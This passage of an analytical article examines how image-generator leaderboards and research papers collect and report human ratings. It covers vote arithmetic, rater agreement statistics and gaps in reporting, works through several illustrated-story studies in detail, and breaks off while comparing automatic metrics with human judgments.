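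The two boards rank models in a fairly similar order but agree less on the gaps between them. Both place Grok Imagine Image 2.0 almost level with MAI-Image-2.6. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst leads Grok by 91 points in Arena's art category and by 42 on the other board, which imply win rates of 63% and 56%. The prompts, the voters and perhaps the models' settings differ, so both figures could be right.

Scores from different dates can be even harder to compare. This table shows an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's board, from around June 2026, beside the later one:

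| Model | Earlier score | Later score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Image 2 (high) | 1,339 | 1,171 | −168 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (high) | 1,265 | 1,105 | −160 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 | 1,265 | 1,020 | −245 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1,255 | 1,124 | −131 |
| Cosmos3-Super (agentic) | 1,230 | 993 | −237 |

A shift in the zero point alone would have lowered every score by the same amount, but GPT Image 1.5 and HiDream went from a tie to an 85-point gap. HiDream and Cosmos3 had been on the earlier board for less than a month, so their first scores may have been based on few votes. Artificial Analysis may also have changed its method, since its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* now describes version 2.1 of the benchmark. Either way, a 168-point fall doesn't mean that GPT Image 2 got worse.

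### Who votes and what the votes reward

Voters on these boards are self-selected. They probably know more about image generators than most people, and they want something in return, such as free images. At launch, Artificial Analysis's board had over 45,000 votes and offered visitors a personal ranking of the models after they had voted 30 times. Neither leaderboard shows the ages or countries of its voters.

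*Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024), a study by Rapidata, drew on a much broader public. It compared Flux.1, DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion on 282 prompts, mostly from existing test sets such as DrawBench. Each model made four images per prompt, giving 16 comparisons for every pair of models. For each of three questions, 26 people voted on each comparison, for a total of over two million votes. The 144,292 voters came from 145 countries, with slightly too many from Africa and Europe and too few from Asia and North America. Each session had at most three tasks, one of which could be a check on the voter. The paper reports that collection took only a few days and calls the study by far the largest evaluation of image generators.

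The number of votes makes the results look more precise than they are. On each question, every pair of models received 117,312 votes, which would give a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points if the votes were independent. But the votes cover only 282 prompts. If the win rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin is about 2.3 points, however many people vote.

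The voters' breadth is a more convincing advantage, and so are the three separate questions. Flux.1 came first on all three, but the order below it changed:

- "Which image do you prefer?" put DALL-E 3 and Midjourney about level and Stable Diffusion last.
- The question of which image was more believable and had fewer strange details put Stable Diffusion second.
- "Which image better reflects the caption above them?" put DALL-E 3 just behind Flux.1.

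For the prompt "A sign that says 'Diffusion'", Stable Diffusion made a realistic picture that ignored the prompt. Ignoring the prompt made the picture lose on alignment but could help it win on plausibility. To make sure voters read the caption for the third question, Rapidata revealed it one word at a time and unlocked the images only after the voter confirmed reading it.

On a public board with one vote per comparison, each vote combines qualities such as attractiveness and accuracy, and each voter decides how much each one counts. An attractive picture with a small mistake will probably beat a plainer correct one, because voters see the attraction at a glance but have to read the prompt carefully to notice the mistake. The votes are a fair measure of what visitors like, but a publisher who needs accurate diagrams would be better served by a test with a narrower question.

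The prompts also affect which generator wins. One that is excellent at fantasy portraits will do well on a site where many people ask for them. Test prompts, on the other hand, can be unlike anything people ask for. One of Rapidata's was "Tcennis rpacket.", for which DALL-E 3 produced a tennis racket and Flux.1 something more like a packet, and it's hard to say which was right.

Developers use the results in advertising. In August 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced that the model had gained 79 Elo points over its predecessor, which means voters would choose the new version over the old one about 61% of the time. In Arena's art category in November, the gap was 57 points, or 58%, and on the Artificial Analysis board it was 45 points, or 56%.

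A developer can also gain a little by entering several versions of a model. If five versions are equally good and each score has a margin of error of 9 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average, which is about the size of the gap between first and second place on both boards.

### Arbitrary votes

Some voters click at random, and others may try to help a particular company. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) argues that there is a more basic problem even when everyone votes honestly. In a small experiment on open-ended research questions, careful annotators with clear guidelines agreed poorly about which of two chatbots gave the better answer, whether the chatbots were close in performance or far apart. In the image-grid study, by contrast, raters agreed less when the systems were closer.

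Public voting sites have difficulty removing bad votes because they can't tell from low agreement whether a voter was careless or the question was a matter of taste. A dishonest voter can also avoid detection by using prompts on which honest people disagree. Image leaderboards should have the same problem, since a prompt like "a dreamy landscape" has no right answer.

Scores still contain some information when some votes are arbitrary. If 40% of voters choose at random and the rest choose A over B 82% of the time, A's win rate falls to 69% and its lead shrinks from 263 Elo points to 141. A still ranks above B, but it takes more votes to establish that. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* accepts that arbitrary votes carry useful signals about models, but warns that a leaderboard dominated by open-ended prompts may fail to show real differences in particular skills.

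The operators' designs address part of this criticism. Arena has separate rankings for categories such as art, and these can show differences that a single score hides. Microsoft, for example, announced a gain of 91 points for rendered text and 79 overall. Artificial Analysis keeps the votes blind, which makes it harder to favour a company, although a voter who knows a model's style may still recognise it. Rapidata's check tasks can catch careless voters.

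*GenAI Arena* (2024), a paper on an open voting site for image and video generators, presents error bars from 1,000 bootstrap samples as evidence that its Elo scores are reliable. These error bars estimate how much the scores would change with another batch of similar votes, but not how much they would change with different kinds of voters or prompts. If many voters never read the prompt, resampling the votes doesn't remove the effect on the scores.

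## Surveys of what published studies report

The wording of a question, the choice of raters and the number of prompts can all change a score, but readers can account for these choices only if researchers report them. Several teams have read large numbers of papers and counted how often researchers report them.

### Image and video generation

Before designing their own study, Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers. They searched for "text to image" in the proceedings of three computer vision conferences (CVPR, ICCV and ECCV) from 2017 to 2022 and added recent papers from elsewhere. Seventeen of the 37 relied only on automatic measures. The other 20 used human raters, and gave these details:

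| Detail | Papers out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Question and answer options | 20 |
| Number of samples rated | 18 |
| Number of raters | 11 |
| Instructions to raters | 5 |
| Number of ratings per sample | 4 |
| Where the raters came from | 3 |
| Pay | 3 |
| Qualifications required of raters | 2 |
| Agreement between raters | 0 |

Ten of the 20 papers had raters choose the best image, nine had them rank several, and three used a numeric scale, so some used more than one method. Only those three could have reported a mean opinion score. Many papers tested fewer than 100 images per model.

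Zhang and colleagues, who developed the T2VHE protocol, similarly surveyed 89 papers on video generation published since 2016. They included work from major conferences and journals as well as "popular" papers, which is a looser rule than a keyword search. Seventeen papers used rating scales with three or five points, eight trained the raters they recruited from their own laboratories, and two checked agreement between raters. Nine showed the rating interface, and none shared the code for it.

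The survey's text also states that 44 of the 89 papers used only automatic metrics, but its paper-by-paper tables mark only 34 entries that way, one of them a duplicate. The tables are probably right. They show 56 entries with human raters, of which 39 used comparisons and 17 used scales without comparisons. That fits the statement that nearly 70% of the human studies used comparisons. If only 45 papers had used raters, the same 17 would leave 28 that used comparisons, or about 62%.

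The same tables show that rater training became more common, from one of the 21 human studies up to 2022 to three of 23 in 2023 and six of 12 in 2024. The share of studies that reported the number of raters fell, from 18 of 21 up to 2022 to seven of 12 in 2024. These groups are small, and three of the six studies that trained raters in 2024 introduced benchmarks or automatic scorers, for which human ratings matter more than they do in a paper about a new generator.

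### What readers cannot work out

Readers need the number of samples to judge whether a result could be luck. If raters prefer Model A 60% of the time, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points with 10 independent choices and 0.6 points with 23,040. Those are the smallest and largest sample sizes in a survey of papers on generated text, so readers can't assume a usual number.

The number of ratings per sample matters just as much. *COLLAR*, a 2026 paper on controlling where objects appear in an image, had 20 computer science students each rate 40 randomly selected images from four methods. It does not report whether the students all saw the same 40. If they did, each method was judged on about ten images, and its score would have a margin of error of ±0.51 under the variances assumed earlier for dividing a fixed number of ratings. If each student had a different set, each method was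 judged on about 200 images, and the margin would be ±0.17.

In *It Takes Two to Tango*, a paper on improving image quality when a generator runs for only a few steps, Cisneros-Velarde (2025) looked at how some well-known image papers, not chosen systematically, described their raters. The paper for GLIDE, a generator that Otani and colleagues later tested, reported 2,500 pairwise choices but not how many people made them. Choices made by 250 people would be much better evidence of what people in general prefer than the same number made by three, which would mostly reflect those three people's tastes.

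Even when a paper gives the number of raters, readers can't tell how many ratings each study collected unless it also explains how the raters shared the work. The paper on SR3, a method for enlarging small images, reports that 50 people each compared 50 pairs, but it covers twelve separate studies. As Cisneros-Velarde notes, there were 30,000 choices if all 50 people took part in every study, but only 2,500 if they were divided among the studies. The margin of error in each study would be about 2 percentage points in the first case and 7 in the second. The Latent Diffusion paper, which introduced the method behind Stable Diffusion, says it followed SR3's protocol but gives neither the number of raters nor the number of comparisons per rater. The ControlNet paper gives both numbers, reporting that 12 people each ranked 20 groups of five images.

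Cisneros-Velarde's own study reports 33 raters for each of three generators, and says that 91.18% of raters mostly preferred the new method for one generator and 76.47% did for another. No whole number out of 33 gives either percentage, but 31 out of 34 and 26 out of 34 do. The discrepancy is harmless, but readers can notice it only because the paper gives the number of raters.

The instructions given to raters can affect what a preference percentage measures. According to Cisneros-Velarde's main text, raters chose the image with better quality. According to the appendix, raters for one of the three generators first had to choose the image that better matched its intended subject, such as a miniature poodle, and consider quality only if the two matched equally well. The 61% preference for the new method on that generator therefore partly measures alignment.

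An even larger effect can go unnoticed when a paper doesn't describe its raters. In the experiment by Otani and colleagues, changing only the worker filter moved Stable Diffusion's fidelity score by more than a point, so a reader who sees only "raters scored the images" is missing a detail that can change the score that much.

Omitting rater agreement, or describing it only in words, can hide differences between parts of a study. *TerraVis* (2026), a study of whether generated images are consistent with the real world, had three Mechanical Turk workers rate each image. It describes their agreement as high but also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.69 on one set of prompts and 0.51 on the other. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three workers' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.87 on the first set and 0.76 on the second.

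Readers also need to know the time per task to judge whether the pay was fair. Otani and colleagues paid $0.05 per rating, which came to $10 an hour on COCO captions but $12.90 on DrawBench, where raters worked faster.

The last missing detail is the interface. Otani and colleagues found that the CogView2 paper showed raters every image at 256 by 256 pixels, while the StackGAN paper showed different models at different resolutions. Raters in the StackGAN study may have preferred a model partly because its pictures were larger or sharper. If a paper doesn't mention the display size, readers can't rule this out.

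### Whether reporting has improved

No one seems to have repeated the count by Otani and colleagues on newer image papers. The best evidence on whether reporting has improved comes from two large surveys in language research, both published in 2026.

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that had people judge long pieces of generated text. They checked each paper for 20 details and expected most studies to report 15 or 16. The median was 7, and only five papers reported more than 13. About half included guidelines for the raters, 9% gave any statistical measures, and none used a power analysis, a calculation of how many samples a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The most common number of raters was three.

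Here are the three surveys side by side:

| Detail | Text-to-image, mostly 2017–2022 (20 papers) | Video, 2016–2024 (56 entries) | Long text, 2024–2025 (284 papers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of samples | 90% | not counted | 85% |
| Number of raters | 55% | about 75% | 77% |
| Pay | 15% | not counted | 29% |
| Agreement | 0% | 4% | 46% |

The rise in the last row may be due to the field as much as the date, since language researchers have long built labelled datasets and agreement between labellers is a standard topic in their field.

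Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Who Annotates in NLP?* because they followed one field over time. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged data, from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025, and calculated the share of relevant details reported for each task. The average share rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and more slowly after 2022, when the field's main conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and raters. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist substantially improved reporting straight away. It may have formalised habits that were already spreading, since the NeurIPS machine learning conference had introduced a similar checklist in 2021.

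Papers most often reported where the raters came from (90%), their expertise (87%) and the number of items (86%). Only 34% made their guidelines available, 24% described the raters' language ability and 19% described any training. Papers that used people to evaluate a model consistently reported less than papers that used them to build a dataset. Reporting levelled off for both kinds of paper at about the same time, so the plateau in the overall average does not seem to come only from the large increase in evaluation papers after 2022.

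TextCanvasBench (2026), a benchmark for images that contain long texts, describes how the researchers drew 200 prompts. This description shows that the sample favoured prompts with more text, so the scores may not apply to simpler images. The paper also gives the number of ratings per image (three), shows the interface, reports the ordinal form of Krippendorff's alpha and calculates confidence intervals by resampling the prompts. TerraVis gives the rating platform, the number of ratings per image and the agreement between raters. None of the 20 papers with human raters in the survey by Otani and colleagues reported as much. But TextCanvasBench and TerraVis are about evaluation, while most of the older papers introduced new generators. A fair test of progress would compare those older papers with recent ones that also introduce generators, such as COLLAR.

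### Good reporting and good ratings

These surveys count only what researchers reported. Kunilovskaya and colleagues do not treat a missing detail as evidence that a step didn't happen. For example, a team may have trained its raters but cut the description to save space.

A badly designed study can also score well, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a detail without judging whether it was adequate. An alpha of 0.13 counts as much as an alpha of 0.9. Still, a paper that reported all 20 details of a badly designed study would be more useful than one that reported none, because readers could see what was wrong with the study.

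The surveys are also rating studies, with similar problems. In Mei and colleagues' survey, agreement between the readers and the two lead researchers on yes-or-no questions had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.51, and the readers recorded only the first human study in each paper. In the survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, two people reading the same paper gave the same answer 79% of the time, and they disagreed most about loosely described matters such as guidelines and expertise. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation". They warn that this may make reporting look better than it is, because papers that mention human ratings there probably describe them more fully.

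To find out whether the ratings were good, someone would have to repeat the studies with new raters, but missing details make that difficult. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite research that found many human evaluations of language systems impossible to reproduce fully because the papers left out essential information.

### A reporting template and its use

Otani and colleagues published a template for reporting a human study, with their own COCO experiment as the example. It has these entries:

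- Prompts and ratings: the numbers of captions, ratings per item and raters
- Models tested
- Method: the type of scale and the criteria
- Raters: the platform and the qualifications required
- Pay per task
- Materials: pictures of the interface and the instructions
- Agreement: the coefficient and its value for each criterion

A fill-in-the-blank paragraph also has spaces for the average number of tasks per rater, the median time per task and the resulting hourly wage. Readers can use these numbers to check the study's arithmetic. In the COCO example, 1,000 captions, five sources and three ratings give 15,000 tasks, or 101.4 for each of 148 raters, which matches the average in the paper.

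The template has no entry for confidence intervals, although Otani and colleagues recommend elsewhere in the paper that small studies report statistical significance and the size of the difference. It also has no entry for whether the researchers trained the raters, how many ratings they rejected, or how many images they generated for each prompt before choosing one. Without that last entry, a team could complete the template after showing raters only its model's best images.

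There is some evidence that researchers use the advice, but less that they use the template. Neece and colleagues state that their highway-hazard study followed the recommendations of Otani and colleagues, and their fidelity scale runs from "Looks like an AI-generated photo" to "Looks like a real photo", as in the original. But for these ratings they reported the average gap between two reviewers instead of Krippendorff's alpha, so the agreement can't be compared directly with that in the original study. They also averaged all the ratings together, while Otani and colleagues averaged each image's ratings first.

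Other recent papers report some of the same details for different reasons. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators automatically, reports paying its raters about $10 an hour and cites the NeurIPS code of ethics. Conference rules may therefore do more than a voluntary template to get studies to report pay.

*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer template, an evaluation card for systems in which people work with a language model. The card's five questions cover what the researchers evaluated, how, with whom, for how long, and how they checked the evaluation itself. Ma and colleagues applied the card to 39 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that only five had more than 30 participants and only one reported Cronbach's alpha.

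Ma and colleagues also tested whether the card helps. Two doctoral students each read a paper from outside their own field and wrote a plan for reproducing its evaluation, then revised the plan after seeing the paper's card. The revised plans were more detailed and accurate. One student had at first missed two of the paper's three evaluations and added them after seeing the card. The test had only two students and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from making a second attempt. Ma and colleagues also warn that busy researchers may fill in such cards with as little as possible, as some machine learning practitioners have done with similar forms for datasets.

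## Studies of illustrated stories, read closely

Readers can often use the numbers in a paper to work out some of the details it omits about its human study. Several recent papers on illustrated stories report enough numbers to try this, and they also give raters a harder task than judging single pictures.

### Judging across pictures

In an illustrated story, the plot determines what must stay the same from picture to picture and what must change. *CANVAS* (Mondal, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a museum heist in five pictures. Lena wears a blue dress in the first two, a security jacket in the next two and the dress again in the last. The gallery must keep its layout whenever the story returns to it, but its display case must be empty after the theft. A rater who penalised every change would mark down correct pictures for the new clothes and the empty case.

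A consistent sequence of pictures can still fail to tell the story. *KathaTrace* (Murthy, Monsefi and Ramnath, 2026) gives the example of a poor man who finds treasure, shares it and earns respect for his honesty. If the pictures leave out the sharing, the man, the treasure and the final scene may all look right, but the story seems to be about wealth or luck. Questions about picture quality miss this kind of failure. People gave the pictures from one of the paper's set-ups an average quality rating of 4.24. Automatic judges recovered 77.8% of the plot links they were asked about when given the story's text, but only 49.4% when given the pictures.

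The criteria can also conflict. *ViStoryBench* (Zhuang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a deliberately crude method that outputs a copy of a character's reference picture. On automatic measures, it scored 0.98 out of 1 for keeping characters the same across pictures but only 1.21 out of 4 for matching the script. A study of character consistency alone might rank this method first.

Long sequences also take more work to check. Six pictures make 15 pairs to compare, and 16 make 120. Stories in the benchmark average 16.5 pictures, according to the supplement to *ViStoryBench* (2026). Raters can't compare every pair, so some will compare each picture with the one before it and others with the first. Their scores will differ if a character changes slightly from one picture to the next and ends up looking like a different person.

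The rater then has to reduce all this to one number. On the scale in *LogiStory*, 3 means minor inconsistencies, 2 means several noticeable ones and 1 means severe ones. If the heroine has the wrong hair in one picture out of six, raters could reasonably choose any of the three. Mondal and colleagues make this easier by asking raters to judge one target scene and use the rest of the story only as context.

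### Twenty raters and ten stories

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *S2ED*, present software that turns a story into a detailed description of each picture, carrying the characters' appearance forward from one description to the next. They compared it with five other ways of writing the descriptions. Three start from short captions, used alone, with the characters' appearance added, or with layout and mood added. In the other two, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the descriptions from the full story. The image model FLUX.1 drew the pictures for all six.

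Twenty raters with experience in visual storytelling or image assessment each scored 10 stories from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on three criteria. The averages and standard deviations were:

| Method | Character consistency | Story relevance | Visual quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captions alone | 2.3 ± 0.7 | 2.5 ± 0.6 | 2.7 ± 0.7 |
| Captions and appearance | 2.8 ± 0.6 | 2.9 ± 0.6 | 3.0 ± 0.6 |
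| Captions, layout and mood | 3.1 ± 0.6 | 3.0 ± 0.6 | 3.3 ± 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 ± 0.5 | 3.3 ± 0.6 | 3.4 ± 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3 ± 0.5 | 3.4 ± 0.6 | 3.5 ± 0.5 |
| S2ED | 4.4 ± 0.4 | 4.5 ± 0.4 | 4.3 ± 0.5 |

Yin and colleagues also report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.72 and a Cronbach's alpha above 0.8. In separate pairwise tests, raters preferred S2ED's sequence 82% of the time for character consistency, 78% for story relevance and 74% for visual quality.

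The paper describes the 10 stories as "randomly sampled", which could mean either that the researchers drew 10 stories once and showed them to everyone or that each rater got a separate draw. The larger of the paper's two story collections, based on the cartoon *The Flintstones*, has 166 stories. If each rater had a separate draw from it, two raters would have had 0.6 stories in common on average. About 48 stories would have had no rater, 61 would have had one, and 57 would have had two or more. Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of ratings for every item, so the researchers couldn't have calculated it in the usual way.

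The kappa therefore suggests that all 20 raters saw the same 10 stories. If so, each sequence has 20 ratings, which is plenty for measuring agreement, but the averages depend on just 10 stories. If each rater had drawn stories separately, the study would have covered about 118 stories but left almost no data for measuring agreement.

Ten stories are probably enough to support the main conclusion. S2ED leads Gemini by 1.1 points in character consistency. Chance in the choice of stories could explain that lead only if its standard deviation across stories were more than 1.5 points, which is unlikely on a five-point scale. It is less clear how far the result extends to other stories. Yin and colleagues don't specify whether the raters saw the *Flintstones* stories or those based on *Shakoo Maku*, an Arabic-language children's series. Raters who know *The Flintstones* might reward pictures that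 look like the cartoon, even when asked about consistency.

A single sentence would have made clear how much the raters' items overlapped. *VIS-Ground* (2026), a paper on generating story videos, makes clear that three raters each scored the same 50 outputs. LogiStory's design is a compromise, with 30 raters and at least five ratings per sequence. If the study used all 60 stories in the paper's collection, each person rated about 10, as in S2ED, but the averages cover six times as many stories as they would if everyone had rated the same 10.

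### Checking averages of whole numbers

S2ED's printed score for character consistency is 4.4 ± 0.4. Whole-number ratings can't produce that combination. For any given average, the spread is smallest when every rating is one of the two nearest whole numbers. An average of 4.4 then needs 60% of the ratings to be 4 and 40% to be 5, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49. In general, if f is the decimal part of the average, the smallest possible standard deviation is

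√(f × (1 − f))

Rounding doesn't explain the discrepancy. The true average could be as low as 4.35, but the minimum standard deviation would then be 0.48, and a figure that rounds to 0.4 must be below 0.45. The 4.5 ± 0.4 for story relevance has the same problem, since its minimum is 0.50. Gemini's 3.5 ± 0.5 for visual quality is possible only if nearly every rating was a 3 or a 4.

There is an innocent explanation. The figures after the ± probably describe averages, such as the 10 story averages or the 20 rater averages, which vary less than single ratings do. Raters might also have been allowed to use half points. The 95% margin of error for S2ED's score is about ±0.29 if the 0.4 is the spread of 10 story averages, or about ±0.19 if it is the spread of 20 rater averages. Both are far smaller than the lead of 1.1. Confusing the spread of averages with the spread of single ratings matters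 more to someone planning a new study, who would badly underestimate how much single ratings vary.

Other studies show how much ratings usually vary. In *Look-Before-Move* (2026), a paper on choosing camera shots in 3D stories, 95 people scored the shots from 0 to 5 for how well they presented the subject, the action and the intent of the story. The paper gives the count of every score. Of the 285 ratings for its own method, 92 were 5, 145 were 4 and 48 were 3 or lower, with an average of 4.09 and a standard deviation of 0.84. In *Audit & Repair* (Akdemir, Kazimi and Yanardag, 2025), 50 people recruited through Prolific rated illustrated stories made by six methods, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.88 to 1.29.

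An average can also show how many ratings went into it. LogiStory's table has nine scores for aesthetic appeal (2.4, 2.6, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.8, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6), and all are multiples of 0.2, as averages of five whole-number ratings would be. If the last digit were equally likely to be odd or even, all nine would be even about once in 500 times. The scores for the other criteria, such as 2.33 and 4.38, don't follow this pattern. So each method's appeal score may come from five ratings in total rather than five per story. In that case, the gap between the 4.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o with GPT-image-1 and the 4.2 for LogiStory is a total of two points across five ratings.

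Akdemir and colleagues report that each participant saw 144 pictures, but their appendix describes six methods, five stories and six pictures per story, which makes 180. Four stories would give 144, so the mismatch may be a small slip in describing the design.

### What the agreement figures describe

Fleiss's kappa counts only identical scores as agreement, so 0.72 on a five-point scale is remarkably high. The averages and spreads in S2ED's table imply a chance agreement of roughly 0.3. With a kappa of 0.72, two raters would then choose the same score about 80% of the time, which would require about 18 of the 20 raters to give a typical sequence the same score. In the experiment by Otani and colleagues, the most carefully screened group of raters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.53 for fidelity.

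The kappa may be correct, since the sequences differed widely in quality. But the researchers may have first merged neighbouring scores, for example into poor, middling and good, which usually raises kappa. Akdemir and colleagues report similar values, between 0.67 and 0.74 for each method, and call the statistic Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters. Their study had 50, so they presumably averaged it over pairs.

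It is also unclear whether S2ED computed Cronbach's alpha across the 20 raters or across the three criteria. Across raters, an alpha of 0.8 would be surprisingly low beside such a high kappa, because the combined scores of 20 raters who agree that closely should have a reliability of about 0.98. S2ED therefore probably computed alpha across the criteria, which also fits the paper's term for it, "internal reliability".

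The six methods also rank in the same order on all three criteria. Better descriptions could improve all three scores at once. But the same image model drew all the pictures, and the methods' average scores for visual quality still range from 2.7 to 4.3. Part of that range may be real, since detailed descriptions can lead to more polished pictures. Part of it may reflect a general impression, if raters who liked a consistent, easily followed story also gave its pictures higher scores. Yin and colleagues could test this by having other raters score the same pictures one at a time, in random order, without the rest of the story.

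Readers also need to check which task a coefficient comes from. Mondal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.74 for three experts who scored pairs of pictures to validate an automatic evaluator. The 15 people in the paper's preference study did a different task. The kappa of 0.845 in the abstract of *KathaTrace* is for trained annotators who labelled the story collection. When participants compared finished storyboards, ordinal Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero for some ratings.

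Murthy and colleagues attribute the low alpha values to ratings bunched on the positive side, where chance alone produces a lot of agreement. This is a fair defence of their main result, because if nearly everyone mildly prefers the new method's storyboards, the average preference is informative even though alpha is low. But the ratings then give almost no information about which stories the method improved most.

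### Agreement after dropping half the methods

LogiStory's alphas rose when the researchers kept only four of the eight methods, although the ratings came from the same 30 people. The obvious explanation is that the remaining methods were easier to tell apart, and the published averages allow a rough test of it. Alpha is approximately the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items. If raters disagreed by the same amount about every method, and only the spread of the methods' averages changed, alpha would have moved to the values in the third column:

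| Criterion | Alpha, eight methods | Expected for four methods | Reported for four methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instance consistency | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Narrative causality | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Story readability | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Aesthetic appeal | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

A wider spread of averages accounts for little of the increase. For aesthetic appeal, the four methods are closer together than the full set, because three of them scored between 2.6 and 3.0. The estimate is crude, since it ignores differences between stories, and the number of methods is nine in the table but eight in the text. Leaving out Nano Banana, Google's image model, changes the estimates by no more than 0.03.

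So the raters must also have agreed better about the four remaining methods than about the four the researchers dropped, or the quality of the remaining four must have varied more from story to story. There are 70 ways to choose four methods out of eight, and each would give a different alpha. The researchers chose their four after seeing the ratings, so the alphas for all eight are a better guide to how reliable the ratings were.

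The smaller set also leaves out the most important comparisons. On the instance consistency criterion, which covers characters, objects and settings, LogiStory scored 4.25. The closest scores were 4.38 for GPT-4o with GPT-image-1 and 4.20 for Nano Banana, and neither is among the four. According to the text, LogiStory beat every other method on this criterion, but it is second in the table.

### Preference rates and the missing opponent

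S2ED's preference rates are hard to interpret because the main text gives neither the number of choices nor the baseline. An 82% win rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points with 200 independent choices and 17 with 20. The same rate would also be much less impressive against plain captions than against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Judging by the ratings, S2ED's opponent was probably either the strongest baseline or a mixture of all five. If raters' impressions of each method follow a bell curve, S2ED's 1.1-point lead over Gemini in character consistency would produce an 82% win rate when single ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.85, almost the same as in Look-Before-Move. S2ED's 2.1-point lead over captions alone would require a standard deviation of 1.6, which is larger than in any of the other studies.

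The same calculation casts some doubt on the kappa of 0.72. If nine raters in ten gave each sequence the same score, single ratings would have a standard deviation of around 0.5, and S2ED should have beaten Gemini about 94% of the time. Choosing and rating are different tasks, so their results needn't match exactly, but the preference rates suggest more disagreement than the kappa does.

Mondal and colleagues describe their preference test much more fully. They took 60 scenes from 20 stories and paired their method's version of each with those from four baselines, making 240 pairs. Raters chose A, B or a tie on background, props, characters and overall quality. The method's overall win rate was 86.7% against the AutoStudio baseline and 68.3% against the strongest baseline. With 60 pairs per baseline, these rates correspond to 52 and 41 wins.

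Their highest figure, 90.9% for background and props against AutoStudio, isn't possible with 60 pairs. It matches 50 wins out of 55, so the researchers may have left out five ties. Counting each tie as half a win would give 87.5%. The effect is small here, but leaving out ties could make a slight lead look large in a close contest with many ties.

The 68.3% comes from 60 choices, but the scenes come from only 20 stories. A method that draws a character well in one scene will probably do so in the next, so the choices are probably not independent. If they were, the margin of error would be about 12 points, and the method would be clearly ahead. In the worst case, the three scenes from each story amount to a single observation, which widens the margin to about 20 points and makes a tie just possible.

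All 15 raters were volunteers from the researchers' own group. They didn't know which method had made which sequence, and the order was random in each trial. They probably couldn't recognise their group's method by its style, because the team rebuilt all the baselines on the Gemini image model that its own method uses, which should have given every sequence a similar look. They might still have recognised the stories, since the group had prompted GPT-5.2, a language model, to write one of the story collections to test long-range continuity, the strength of its method. The researchers sampled from several collections, so how much this one could have helped their method depends on how many of its stories they used.

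### Whether raters should know the story

Yin and colleagues put the questionnaire, instructions and rating scales for S2ED in a supplement. Those documents would show whether raters could use half points, whether the pairwise form named an opponent, and whether the instructions allowed for changes that the plot requires, such as new clothes. They would also show whether raters read the story before scoring the pictures, which matters a great deal for story relevance, and might explain how the researchers assigned stories to raters. The number of preference choices and the basis of the two agreement coefficients are less likely to be there, because they concern the results and analysis.

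A rater who has read the story can check the pictures against it but can't easily judge whether they make sense on their own. LogiStory's raters had the full text in front of them when they rated readability, meaning how clearly they could understand the story from the pictures alone. Someone who already knows that the crow drops pebbles into the bottle to raise the water will find the pictures easy to follow, even if a new reader would be lost.

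Murthy and colleagues, by contrast, showed participants only the pictures, in random left-right order, without the story, the captions or the names of the methods. Some trials were attention checks or repeats, and they calculated confidence intervals by resampling participants. However, several of the 15 questions required knowledge of the story. One asked whether the pictures supported "the intended moral meaning rather than a different interpretation". Another asked which storyboard better preserved the story's meaning. Without the text, participants could only guess the intended meaning, and they may have chosen the clearer sequence instead.

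Questions with checkable answers avoid both problems, and LogiStory's causality questions come close to this. For each important event in a story, raters answered yes or no to whether a given result follows a given action in the pictures. But raters can see from the question what should happen, and the right answer for a good sequence is always "yes", so someone who clicked "yes" without looking would give every method full marks. Adding a few questions about events that aren't in the story would expose such raters. The protocol also defines the score as a percentage, but the table lists values from 1.73 to 4.26 without explaining the conversion.

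A stricter test would show people only the pictures and ask an open question, such as "Why do the villagers respect this man?" Researchers would compare the answers with a list of acceptable ones fixed in advance, which Murthy and colleagues already have for each of their 28,712 plot questions. This would test whether people can follow the story from the pictures alone. A separate group who had read the text could rate the consistency of the characters.

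## Automatic judges compared with human raters

Automatic metrics predict how people would rate an image, and researchers test them on images that people have already rated. These ratings are noisy, but they are the best available reference for how realistic or beautiful an image looks to people. On questions with a right answer, such as whether a sign is spelled correctly, a metric may be right when the raters are wrong.

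### Scoring single images and ordering models

Researchers can compare an automatic metric with human raters in two ways. They can rank a few hundred images by human score and by automatic score and calculate the rank correlation, usually Spearman's. Or they can average both kinds of score for each image generator and check whether the two averages put the generators in the same order.

A metric can rank generators correctly but score single images poorly, because averaging over many images cancels its random errors. Suppose its scores correlate at only 0.3 with people's opinions of single images, too weakly to reliably pick out individual bad pictures, and one generator's pictures are on average half a standard deviation better than another's. The expected gap between the generators' average metric scores is only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations. With 1,000 images from each generator,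 the standard error of that gap is about 0.045, so the metric will order the two correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

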